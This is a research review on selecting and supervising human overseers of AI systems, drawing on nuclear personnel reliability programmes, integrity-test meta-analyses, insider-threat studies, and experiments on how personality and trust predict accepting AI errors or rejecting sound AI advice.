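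An official who has doubts about someone can suspend them for up to three months at a time, to a maximum of a year, without starting permanent removal. Permanent removal, or decertification, requires written reasons and a review by a more senior official. It is compulsory on some grounds, including drug dealing, severe addiction, any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks, and the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person. Because of that last ground, someone can be removed on suspicion alone. Someone whose problem has gone away can apply to return.

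The Energy Department's own scheme for people who work with nuclear materials relies more on psychology. According to the department's *What Is the HRP?*, the regular reviews include a psychological evaluation, with a psychological test every third year.

### Whom the programme removes

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, published the Defense Department's yearly totals. In 1975 the programme covered 119,625 people and permanently removed 5,128 of them (4.3%). By 1990 it covered 66,510 and removed 1,900 (2.9%). Over the whole period officials gave these reasons:

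| Reason for removal, 1975–1990 | People |
|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation (1978–1989 only) | 10,132 |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 |
| Negligence | 5,146 |

The removal figures have no category for sabotage. Drugs account for 30% of removals, and most of the rest are for conduct that any employer might discipline. The figures don't separate lasting character traits from physical and mental illness, and that combined category makes up only a fifth of the total.

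The yearly removal rate was between 4% and 5% until 1983 and then fell to about 3%. Abrams attributes the fall mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981, which reduced drug use. So the removal rate depends on what the organisation forbids and how hard it looks for violations, as well as on its staff. Abrams also concluded that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with American nuclear weapons at any one time. The 1990 figure doesn't support that very well, because it counts everyone whom commanders took off duty during the year, including some who had only shown poor motivation, and leaves out anyone the commanders missed.

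Removal figures from different programmes can mean different things. *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001), a study by the Oak Ridge research institute ORISE, examined removals from an earlier Energy Department scheme between 1992 and 2000. Doubts about a person's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability generally caused less than 5% of each year's removals. Most of the other people removed had retired, moved into a reclassified job or run into a paperwork delay.

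### Has anyone tested whether it works?

No published study appears to have tested whether the Personnel Reliability Program's judgements predict misconduct. Such a study would be very hard to do, because people who fail the screening never handle the weapons and nobody finds out what they would have done. Researchers would also have hardly any cases to compare, since people who pass almost never attack a weapon.

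Civilian nuclear plants have the same difficulty. Frank, Lindley and Cohen (1981), writing for the US nuclear regulator, found few studies in nuclear settings that had tested whether screening instruments predict later behaviour. *MMPI profiles of troubled employees in relation to nuclear power plant personnel* defends the use of the MMPI, a questionnaire that clinicians use to detect mental disorder. It accepts that an ordinary validity study "is not feasible in security screening", and relies instead on evidence that the questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure. That is a reasonable argument for using the MMPI to detect mental illness, but not for using it to predict sabotage, which most mentally ill people never commit.

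More recent work has mostly not measured whether screening identifies dangerous people. Chirayath (2024), in *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data*, compared drug and alcohol test results across American transport agencies and nuclear plants. Contractors and vendors at the plants failed random tests substantially more often than permanent employees did. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Mitigation* suggests re-examining a sample of completed background checks to see whether staff did them properly. This would catch careless investigators, but it could not show that background checks find dangerous people. *Human Reliability Program* describes these programs as "not a prediction of human behavior".

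The programme has missed people. Between January 1989 and January 1990, according to Abrams, a certified marine shot himself on guard duty at the Bangor submarine base in Washington state, and three certified men linked to the base committed murders. Recent reviews had found nothing wrong with any of the four. None of them attacked a weapon, so these cases are better evidence of how well the programme spots disturbed people than of how well it spots saboteurs.

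In two of the cases, colleagues had noticed warning signs. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that the marine had talked about suicide and reincarnation, but the men around him thought he was joking. One of the killers drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and said he would have no problem killing anyone, but his supervisors never heard about it. A defence official told the auditors that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to a problem. The rules at the time did not require peers to report concerns, but the current manual does.

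These warning signs are easy to overrate in hindsight, because plenty of young servicemen drink too much and make grim jokes, and nobody counted how many of them harmed no one. Still, people who work beside someone every day will notice changes that a hiring test cannot detect. An AI overseer who works alone at home has no such colleagues. The nuclear programme requires a special plan for staff whom nobody routinely observes, with measures such as extra interviews and record checks, and an employer with remote overseers would need something similar.

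### The Army's personality test

Ordinary misconduct is easier to study than sabotage because it is much more common. According to a figure cited in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), about 33% of American service members leave during their first term. About 80% of those departures result from behavioural problems or unsatisfactory performance.

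The Army has tried to predict them with the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS), which measures facets of the Big Five and some military traits, such as courage and a liking for physical exercise. The Army began giving the test to recruits for research in 2009. In 2020, it started a three-year trial of a 120-question version, according to *Army Launches Pilot to Study Personality Assessment Entrance Tests for Recruits* (2020).

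TAPAS uses a forced-choice format. The applicant sees two statements, such as "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm when others panic" (an invented pair), and chooses the one that describes him better. The designers try to pair statements that sound equally flattering, so he can't claim every virtue at once, as he could on an ordinary questionnaire. A computer chooses later pairs based on his earlier answers.

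Baweja and colleagues cite an estimate that 24% to 50% of job applicants deliberately distort their answers. Forced choice should make faking harder, although an applicant who guesses that the Army values fitness can still pick the statement about fitness.

Army research has found that TAPAS scores help predict early departure and disciplinary incidents. In AUSA's *Army Adds New Test for Incoming Soldiers*, an official involved in the trial said that more motivated recruits adapt better to Army life and have fewer disciplinary incidents. She didn't say how large these differences were, and the size matters. If, for example, scores correlated at 0.1 with completing the first term and the Army took only the top-scoring half of its applicants, early departures would fall from 33% to about 30%. That would save a lot of money across tens of thousands of recruits, but an employer hiring six AI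 overseers wouldn't notice the difference.

In its trial, the Army used TAPAS to let people in. Applicants who scored slightly low on the aptitude test, between 45 and 49, were exempt from the usual grading scale if they came in the top half on TAPAS. A weak test does less harm when used this way, because applicants who do badly on it are no worse off than they would be without it.

### Integrity tests

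Employers can also buy integrity tests, which are meant to predict theft, absence and other misconduct. Some have direct questions about how common applicants think stealing is, how severely a firm should punish it and whether they have ever done it. Others look like personality questionnaires, with questions about dependability, impulsiveness and attitudes to authority.

The best-known evidence for integrity tests is *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, in which Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993) pooled 665 correlations based on 576,460 data points. They estimated a validity of 0.41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance, and concluded that the tests also predict misconduct well. These results are far better than anything the flying-school studies found for personality.

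In 2012 Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, arrived at lower figures. Theirs vary widely with who did the study and how the researchers measured misconduct:

| What the test predicted | Source of the evidence | Validity, after statistical corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | Studies by test publishers | 0.27 |
| Job performance | Studies by others | 0.12 |
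| Misconduct | Employees' own reports | 0.42 |
| Misconduct | Reports by other people | 0.11 |
| Misconduct | Employee records | 0.15 |

Part of the disagreement is about which studies to count. In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, a reply to their critics, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) report that only about 30% of the 1993 studies they could obtain met their criteria. Their critics thought they had left out too much and had included some scales that weren't integrity tests. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, attribute the study's cautious conclusions to its limited scope.

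Publishers have an interest in good results, and their figure for job performance is more than twice everyone else's. As the critics pointed out, this gap does not prove bias, because studies by publishers and outsiders may differ in other ways. Still, a buyer who has seen only the publisher's studies should expect the test to perform worse than those studies suggest.

The gap between the correlations for self-reported misconduct (0.42) and recorded misconduct (0.15) is even larger. For self-reports, the same person fills in both the integrity test and the misconduct survey. Someone who admits petty theft on one will probably admit it on the other, so part of the 0.42 may reflect candour rather than honesty at work. Records include only the misconduct that employers discovered, and the missing cases tend to lower the correlation. The true correlation for all misconduct, detected or not, may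 well be between 0.15 and 0.42.

For choosing overseers, the lower end is the safer assumption. Applicants want the job, so they have more reason to hide things than employees answering a researcher's survey. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* warns that studies which test people and measure their misconduct at the same time may overstate how well a test works in hiring. The same report found that integrity tests predict disruptive behaviour in general better than they predict theft alone. Like theft, sabotage is a narrow and hidden kind of misconduct, so the tests may well predict it less accurately than they predict lateness or quarrels with the boss.

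### Is there a saboteur type?

A more specialised test might still find saboteurs if they shared a distinctive character. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research unit, has spent decades studying Americans who betrayed their employers. In a 2019 PERSEREC report, Baweja and colleagues examined whether the Pentagon should give psychological tests to all its applicants. They reviewed the unclassified literature and interviewed nine experts on psychological assessment.

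The researchers found that certain traits recur in cases where insiders attacked their own organisations: narcissism (a sense of entitlement combined with a fragile ego), a lack of empathy, a readiness to manipulate people, low agreeableness and a tendency to anger. But they found no single profile, and noted that traits such as narcissism and introversion are so common that using them to predict attacks would produce many false positives. They called testing every applicant premature and recommended starting with people in the riskiest jobs.

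Even the evidence for a link with narcissism is weaker than it sounds, because much of it comes from case studies of people who had already been caught. Once someone is known to be a traitor, it is easy to see vanity and resentment in their career. To learn whether these traits matter, researchers would also have to study equally vain colleagues who stayed loyal. Baweja and colleagues accept that case studies cannot show how strong any of these links are.

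Screening out a trait could prevent little sabotage even if the trait makes sabotage much more likely. Suppose one applicant in ten has a trait that triples the risk. Three quarters of the saboteurs would come from the applicants without it. An employer who rejected everyone with the trait and hired people without it in their place would lose a tenth of the applicants and prevent only about a sixth of the sabotage.

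The motives of spies also vary too much to suggest a single type. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Money was a motive for 41% of those who began before 1980 and 45% of those who began in the 1980s, but 28% of the 67 who began later. In this last group, the next most common motive was divided loyalties, at 22%, followed by disgruntlement and a wish to please someone, and 68% of the group received no payment. An agency that screened for greed because of the 1980s cases would have been looking for the wrong motive in most later ones.

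*A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) states that some spies hide their intentions when they apply, but that more commonly an employee later ends up in circumstances that make spying look reasonable or even attractive. *Why Spy?* (2017), from the CIA's in-house journal, says that self-interested spies need a personality dysfunction, a personal crisis and an easy opportunity. If that is right, even a perfect personality test at hiring would miss a later crisis, such as a divorce or a lost promotion. Both works draw on experience of cases, and neither measures how much each element contributes.

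The same idea lies behind the Critical Pathway Model, which Baweja and colleagues describe as a leading framework for insider attacks. In this model, a person with certain predispositions comes under stress and begins to behave in ways that worry people, and the organisation fails to respond well. Only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever attack. If this is roughly right, an employer has several chances to step in after hiring, and most of them depend on managers who notice that someone is in trouble and act.

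Character and circumstances are also hard to separate. Baweja and colleagues cite a 2006 study of customer-service staff in which agreeable people misbehaved less at work, partly because they were more satisfied with their jobs. A disagreeable employee may feel wronged more easily, but he may also have been treated worse. An interviewer who meets him for an hour is unlikely to be able to tell the difference.

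### What this means for sabotage of AI

None of these programmes or studies dealt with people who damage AI systems, so applying them to AI overseers takes some guesswork. The first difficulty is deciding what to count as sabotage. Of three claims handlers who dislike a new AI tool, one might secretly spoil its work, another might leave it switched off and do the claims by hand, and the third might tell her manager that it treats customers unfairly and that she won't use it. Only the first is a saboteur, but a survey on whether workers "resist" or "undermine" AI may count all three and so greatly overstate the amount of sabotage.

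These distinctions also affect which evidence to collect. An employer can see non-use in the system's logs, and open protest is already visible. Sabotage is hidden, so company records will miss some of it. An anonymous survey will catch more but over-represent candid people, as integrity tests do. A good study would use both sources, and its survey would ask about specific acts rather than general attitudes.

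Fear of losing one's job is an obvious motive for damaging an AI system, and it could matter more than personality. Insider research offers some support for this because it links attacks to disgruntlement and personal crises, but it does not directly compare these with traits. Employers can also foresee job losses more easily than the personal crises associated with espionage. A company that plans to replace its claims handlers knows when it will tell them, but it may not know about a spy's debts or divorce.

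Whether personality or job insecurity looks more important will depend on which workplaces researchers study. In a single department that has just heard about redundancies, nearly everyone is insecure, so insecurity cannot explain why one person turns to sabotage and another does not, though personality might. Across many companies, only some of which are cutting jobs, insecurity varies more and would probably be a better predictor. Researchers would also need to measure personality before the redundancies are announced, because people prone to worry or resentment may report more insecurity whatever their actual prospects.

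In the meantime, employers have a better reason to act on job insecurity than on personality scores. The best available tests predict recorded misconduct weakly, and employers can't change an applicant's character, but they can avoid putting someone in charge of a system that is about to replace him, or promise him other work first. The Personnel Reliability Program offers a precedent. GAO describes removal from nuclear duty as separate from punishment and says the programme encourages people to step aside temporarily when they are under stress. Even under such a policy, some people will hide their problems.

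The programme's way of classifying jobs also transfers well to AI oversight. An overseer who can only accept or refuse individual recommendations can do limited damage, which someone else can often reverse, but an engineer who can alter the training data or the system's settings without review can do far more. An employer could keep the number of such people small, require a second person to approve their changes and reserve its most intrusive checks for them. The nuclear rules similarly do not allow two staff whose background investigations are still under way to make up a two-person team.

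The requirement of a positive attitude towards the work transfers badly to AI oversight. An employer that demanded enthusiasm for AI would turn away people like the third claims handler, who raise their objections openly and may be right. It would probably catch few saboteurs, because anyone planning to damage the system would have good reason to sound enthusiastic at the interview.

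## Traits that predict accepting an AI's mistakes

Unlike sabotage, accepting an AI's mistakes is common enough to observe in a short experiment with a few dozen volunteers and an assistant that is sometimes wrong. Yet most research on personality and AI uses self-reports instead of counting the mistakes people accept. Researchers ask people how much they trust AI, or how closely they would watch it, and compare the answers with scores on a personality questionnaire.

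In the smaller number of studies that observed behaviour, general traits were weak predictors of accepting an AI's mistakes or didn't predict it at all, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to screen applicants. Trust in the particular system is a better predictor, but an employer can't measure it until the candidate has used the system, and it comes partly from having taken the system's advice.

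### Questionnaires about complacency

Complacency potential is a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little, so it seems relevant to choosing people to oversee AI. Researchers published a questionnaire for it in 1993, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) argued in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that it mostly measured trust in machines and that some of its items mentioned outdated technology such as video recorders. One item is about whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller, and the answer is weak evidence of whether they would watch a machine for errors.

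The case for a new scale rests on experiments about when people stop monitoring automation. Operators who had other work to do became most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable. When they had nothing else to do, its reliability made no difference. Complacent operators therefore seem to be shifting their attention to their other tasks, which may be sensible if the machine hardly ever fails. Eye-tracking studies support this, because operators who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But moving that display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, so people can apparently look at something without paying attention to it.

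Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements, many of them about what people do when they are busy, and put them to 475 online workers. Based on the answers, the statements fell into two groups, one about handing work to automation and one about watching it afterwards, with items such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." The two groups correlated at only 0.14, so someone who likes to delegate to a machine won't necessarily neglect to check it. An employer who wants to screen out people who neglect checking would need the second group of statements.

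Participants in the study imagined that they were very busy and said how often they would check the automation in situations such as riding in a self-driving car or flying a full passenger jet on autopilot. They did no real monitoring. People who thought monitoring was a waste of time said they would do less of it, with a correlation of −0.38. (The −0.42 in the paper's abstract is a regression coefficient.) The same answers correlated more weakly with the 1993 scale (−0.08) and with propensity to trust machines (−0.15), which is a person's general readiness to trust machines before knowing a particular one.

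The correlation of −0.38 is less impressive than it would be if the outcome were what people actually did. The questionnaire and the outcome measure almost the same thing, whether people would bother to monitor a machine when they are busy, so some agreement is expected. The purpose of the items is also obvious, so job applicants could hide a dislike of monitoring even more easily than they can hide misconduct on an integrity test.

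Merritt and colleagues suggest that people may monitor more when the stakes are real, which would leave smaller differences for a questionnaire to predict. They also report that many studies with the 1993 scale found correlations with task performance or error detection, so the −0.08 may understate how useful the old scale is. They recommend testing the new scale with eye tracking, or by timing how long people take to notice a failure. Their participants mostly knew everyday automation such as car navigation, so an employer should also want results from people whose job is to monitor machines.

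### Personality and stated trust

Research on the Big Five has a similar weakness, because it mostly measures how much people say they trust AI. Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in machines*, had students fly a simulated aircraft with help from four AI-guided drones. They had to inspect a series of points while staying out of radar range, and could send the drones to some of the points. Eighty students did this on an ordinary computer and 87 in virtual reality. Before and after the mission, they rated their trust in the drones from 1 to 7.

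Extraverted students trusted the drones more at the start, with a correlation of about 0.32 in both groups. Finding this twice makes it more believable. After one mission on the ordinary computer, the correlation had dropped to 0.19, which could be chance, while calm and emotionally stable students now trusted the drones more (0.29). Initial trust correlated at only 0.35 with trust after the mission in that group, and at 0.41 in virtual reality. Trust between people may develop in the same way, with a general readiness to trust mattering most at the start.

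In *Personality profiles and usage experience are associated with trust and dependence*, Zhang, Zhao and Wang (2026) surveyed 502 generative AI users in China and South Korea and sorted them into three personality profiles. About three quarters were well adjusted, meaning calm, sociable, agreeable, open and conscientious. About 13% were anxious and scored low on the other four traits, and the remaining 13% or so were outgoing but less organised.

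| | Well adjusted | Anxious | Outgoing, less organised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Dependence on AI (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Own critical thinking (1 to 6) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Personality profile accounted for about 14% of the differences in stated trust, after controlling for how much people used AI. This is a fairly large effect for a personality measure. It is awkward for employers because the well-adjusted people, whom most interviewers would want to hire, reported the greatest dependence on AI. They also rated their own critical thinking highest, but a survey cannot show whether they check AI carefully or only believe they do.

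An employer who copied the nuclear programme's demand for emotional stability would turn away many of the people who say they trust AI least. We don't know whether that would let more errors through, because nobody in the survey had to judge an AI's output. Heavier users also reported more trust. Among the well-adjusted, people who used AI for more than ten hours a week rated their trust at 5.2, compared with 3.3 for lighter users. People who trust AI may use it more, or using it may build trust, and a survey taken at one time can't show which.

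The little evidence on reliance itself suggests a weak link with personality. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) cites a 2022 review by Riedl and a 2024 study by Swaroop and colleagues for the conclusion that personality traits, specifically the propensity to trust, do not predict how much people rely on AI. Riedl's review was about trust in AI rather than reliance on it, so it supports this conclusion only indirectly. Swaroop and colleagues have since tried to identify overreliant users with probe questions instead.

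### Who checks and who doesn't

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people differ very widely in how much they check a chatbot's answers. The experiment gave 199 online participants six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that had already answered them. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot told some participants Colombia, the correct answer, and others Venezuela. Each participant got three right answers and three wrong ones. They could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button for a web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

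Eighty-two participants consulted a source other than AI on all six questions, 63 did so on none, and only 54 fell in between. Participants were almost equally likely to check whichever question they were answering, and whether or not the chatbot was right. So they seemed to have a general policy of checking or not checking, rather than picking out suspicious answers.

The experiment took only about 20 minutes on average, which is too short to show that checking an AI's answers is a lasting trait employers could select for. A participant might have checked all six questions because they had decided to be thorough that afternoon, or none because they were in a hurry. To find out whether checking is a lasting habit, researchers would have to test the same people again weeks later, preferably on a different task. The participants also knew that the extension was recording them, and the search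 button encouraged them to check, so they may have been more careful than usual.

Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check answers by opening a web page or consulting a different AI, and more likely to put another question to the same chatbot. An increase of one standard deviation in trust roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with the chatbot's wrong answers, other things being equal. A rough calculation from the published model suggests that trust accounts for only about a fifth of the differences between people in their readiness to check sources other than AI.

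Yazan and colleagues describe this as the effect of prior trust, but they measured trust after the task. They asked about chatbots in general, which may have reduced the influence of the 20-minute task but not removed it. Someone who checked all six of the chatbot's answers had a good chance of finding mistakes, which would have given them reason to trust chatbots less. Low trust may therefore be partly a result of checking rather than its cause. Asking about trust a week before the experiment would have largely avoided this problem.

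Even if trust does come first, selecting distrustful people would not have improved the results. People with high trust accepted the chatbot's answers more readily but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was right and less likely to when it was wrong. Over all six questions the two effects cancelled out, and trust had no detectable relation to accuracy.

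Familiarity with chatbots looks more promising to employers. Participants rated how well they understood seven terms about chatbots and AI. Those who rated themselves one standard deviation higher had about 50% better odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong, with no clear sign that they did worse when it was right. Because this familiarity is knowledge rather than personality, employers could teach it and test it with questions that have right answers, instead of relying on self-ratings.

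People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, while those who consulted more AI sources were slightly more accurate. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which web sources conflict or mislead, so this result probably understates how useful web searches are in general. Employers should still not judge how good an overseer is by how often they check, since a person can check often and reach the wrong answer.

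To remove careless responses, the researchers also excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This is normal practice in online research, where some participants only want the payment. But people who approve everything very quickly are among those an employer would most want screening to identify.

### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. People with less of it might be more prone to overtrust, because checking an AI's work takes more effort than accepting it. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which people with a high need for cognition accepted fewer of an AI's errors. More recent results look contradictory because researchers measured different outcomes.

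Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied whether people choose to use AI at all. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, they gave 498 American adults four simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or finding another word for "enjoy", and made a chatbot optional. Participants used it on 47% of the tasks, and more than a fifth of those asked what day comes two days after Monday consulted it. People with a favourable attitude to AI were more likely to use it. Need for cognition did not predict use, and a strong effect would probably have shown up in a sample of this size.

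Using a chatbot to add 27 and 56 isn't overtrust if the answer is right, so these results don't show who would accept a wrong answer. The attitude questions also came at the end of the survey, when people had just used the chatbot or done without it. In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, participants who had to use AI on two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Since two small tasks can change how often people choose AI this much, that habit is not a very stable basis for selecting overseers.

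In that research, people with a low need for cognition, meaning they disliked thinking, expected help from an AI or another person to save them more time. The predicted saving rose by about five seconds for each point lower on a five-point scale, compared with an average predicted saving from AI of 56 seconds. This expectation might make them more willing to delegate, but a low need for cognition did not predict more AI use among the other people who did the tasks.

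Pitts and colleagues measured how often 50 undergraduates accepted an AI assistant's errors. They gave the students 14 Python programming problems, each with a suggestion from the assistant. Eight suggestions were correct, and six contained planted errors such as a wrong loop condition or a missing bracket. Before starting, the students completed questionnaires measuring six characteristics, including their programming knowledge, general trust in AI and need for cognition. None of the six scores significantly predicted how many of the flawed suggestions a student followed.

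Need for cognition did correlate with appropriate reliance, at 0.37. This is consistent with the previous result because the researchers measured appropriate reliance over all 14 problems, so a student could score higher by refusing bad suggestions or by accepting good ones. Students with a high need for cognition clearly accepted more of the good ones. An employer who knew only about this correlation might choose thoughtful people to catch errors, but the study had no good evidence that they catch more.

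The null result is tentative for two reasons. With 50 students, a correlation had to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest but useful effect. The questions about need for cognition were also all about programming, such as whether students enjoyed understanding how code works. Students who enjoy that are usually better at programming, so their good judgement may have come from skill rather than a general love of thinking. Self-rated programming knowledge had almost exactly the same correlation with appropriate reliance as need for cognition did.

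On this evidence, need for cognition doesn't determine who uses AI, and it may or may not help people reject wrong output. The trait could still be useful in jobs where an overseer has to work through long arguments, but an employer choosing people to judge an AI's code would do better to test whether they can find bugs.

### Trust in the system at hand

In the study by Pitts and colleagues, students who followed more of a chatbot's flawed suggestions tended to report more trust in it after the task (a correlation of 0.44). Their general trust in AI, which they rated before the task, did not predict how many flawed suggestions they followed. Students who followed more of them also tended to be more satisfied with the chatbot (a correlation of 0.35).

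Trust did not necessarily cause all of these errors, because missing errors also leads to high trust. A student who doesn't notice that a suggestion is flawed has no reason to rate the assistant lower. Pitts and colleagues think that trust and missed errors reinforce each other. Their data fit that account but cannot show a cycle, because the students rated their trust in the chatbot only once, at the end.

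*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) provides better evidence that taking advice can raise trust. Two hundred Americans planned events such as a camping trip or a dinner party, and could ask for an AI-written plan from which the researchers had secretly removed an important step. People who were more confident in the AI and less confident in themselves were more likely to ask for the AI's plan. Those who used it wrote more detailed plans but tended to overlook the missing step, even though the researchers had warned them that AI makes mistakes and offered $10 for the most complete plan.

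In a second experiment with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who received the advice. Receiving it raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. Because the choice was random, the increase can't be explained by trusting people seeking out the advice. A candidate's trust in a system after a trial period will therefore partly reflect how much advice she has taken from it, not only her character.

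Srinivasan and Thomason asked about trust before each decision, which is the right order for testing whether trust predicts what people do. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned who had been right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Sixty participants were laypeople answering school science questions, and 20 were doctors diagnosing patients from a list of symptoms. For cases where a participant and the AI had at first disagreed, the researchers checked whether the participant's latest trust rating predicted a switch to the AI's answer.

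The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Across the three groups of participants, the correlation between trust and accepting wrong advice ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. These correlations can't be compared with the much smaller ones in the research on general traits, because the researchers pooled all the decisions made at each level of trust and correlated the averages, which hides most of the variation between individual decisions. If the doctors' decisions had been split evenly between high and lower trust, the gap between 26% and 8% would amount to a correlation of about 0.24 across individual decisions.

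The pooling also mixes a person's general tendency to trust with their reaction to the AI's recent performance. A rating of 9 may come from a trusting person or from a sceptical person who has just seen the AI get eight problems right in a row. Only the general tendency would be useful in hiring, but the reaction to recent performance is a reason to monitor overseers after a run of good results, when their trust is likely to be highest.

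Extraversion correlated at 0.32 with initial trust in the drones, and trust correlated at 0.44 with accepted errors among the programming students. If a general trait like extraversion affects accepted errors only through trust, multiplying the two correlations gives a rough validity of 0.14, about the same as personality tests achieved in flying schools. The true figure could well be lower, since the effect of extraversion on trust faded after one mission and part of the 0.44 comes from errors raising trust rather than the reverse.

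Trust in a particular system is more useful for supervising overseers than for hiring them. An employer could occasionally ask overseers how much they trust the system and look more closely at the work of those who answer 9 or 10, the range in which Srinivasan and Thomason found the most overtrust. Asking does not seem to change behaviour much, since laypeople who rated their trust after every problem accepted 35% of the wrong advice and those who never rated it accepted 37%. But employees would soon learn which answers attract attention. Inferring trust from their behaviour would avoid this, but none of the several methods the researchers tried could reliably identify when trust was very high or very low.

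### Comparing the predictors

The table gives the main results for each predictor. The effect sizes are on different scales, so a bigger number does not always mean a stronger effect. Odds figures show how much the odds change when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

| Predictor | What it predicted | Sample | Effect size | Behaviour observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 complacency scale | Stated monitoring in imagined situations | 475 online workers (Merritt and colleagues) | r = −0.08 | No |
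| Attitude to monitoring (2019 scale) | Stated monitoring in imagined situations | Same 475 | r = −0.38 | No |
| Propensity to trust machines | Stated monitoring in imagined situations | Same 475 | r = −0.15 | No |
| Extraversion | Stated trust in drones before the mission | 80 and 87 students (Zhu and colleagues) | r = 0.32 in each group | No |
| Big Five profile | Stated trust in generative AI | 502 users (Zhang and colleagues) | About 14% of differences | No |
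| Need for cognition | Choosing to use AI | 498 US adults (Yu and colleagues) | Not significant | Yes |
| Need for cognition (about programming) | Following flawed suggestions | 50 students (Pitts and colleagues) | Not significant | Yes |
| General trust in AI, rated before the task | Following flawed suggestions | Same 50 | Not significant | Yes |
| Trust in the chatbot just used | Following flawed suggestions | Same 50 | r = 0.44 | Yes |
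| Trust in chatbots, rated after the task | Agreeing with wrong answers | 199 online participants (Yazan and colleagues) | Odds × 2.0 | Yes |
| Self-rated familiarity with chatbots | Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | Same 199 | Odds × 1.5 | Yes |
| Current trust in the AI | Switching to wrong advice | 60 laypeople and 20 doctors (Srinivasan and Thomason) | r = 0.50 to 0.78 between averages | Yes |

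## Traits that predict rejecting sound AI advice

In July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the case to argue that distrusting a machine can do as much harm as trusting it too much. They say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification in favor of their own, which was wrong.

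Algorithm aversion is researchers' term for people's tendency to choose their own judgement over an algorithm's output even though the evidence favours the algorithm. As with overtrust, many studies measure only how much people trusted a system or how often they changed their answer.

### All-or-none beliefs

Some people believe that a machine either works perfectly or is broken. Suppose a radiologist with this belief gets a new tool for finding bleeds and expects it to be almost flawless because computers don't get tired. In the second week, it misses a bleed that she can plainly see. She would put the same mistake by a colleague down to a bad day, but she decides that the tool is defective and stops looking at its flags, even though most of them are right.

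Anyone who held this belief strictly would give up on nearly every useful AI system, because even a tool that is right 95% of the time has a 92% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 50 cases.

*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) presents a questionnaire with separate items for high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking about how it performs. In two studies, people answered the questionnaire and worked with automated aids that sometimes made mistakes. All-or-none thinkers' reported trust fell more after errors, while high expectations alone did not predict the drop. The two scores were only weakly related, so a candidate who expects a lot from AI won't necessarily abandon it after one mistake.

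Other evidence is less clear. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) cites research in which people who expected a lot from automation and trusted it readily lost the most trust when it failed. This may be partly because someone whose trust starts at 9 out of 10 can lose more than someone whose trust starts at 4.

Gibson, Capiola and colleagues report that the questionnaire also has poor internal consistency, meaning that a person's answers to items on the same scale often don't agree. They wrote a more consistent version, but it was no better at predicting what people thought of a system or whether they intended to rely on it. As with the complacency scales, there is little evidence on whether either version predicts what people actually do.

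People in general may not be harsher on machines than on human advisers. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues gave online participants a simulated X-ray task with help from an adviser described as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The adviser was perfect at first, then made errors, then was perfect again. Participants trusted the expert most and the novice least, but they were equally forgiving of all three after the errors. These averages could still hide a minority of all-or-none thinkers.

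Experienced operators may also be less likely to reject a whole system because one part is unreliable. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which fighter pilots each monitored four drones. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones.

### Losing trust, or never having it

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that people's trust fell further after a failure than it rose after a success, although they partly forgave errors that did no harm. An early mistake with visible consequences is therefore likely to reduce trust the most.

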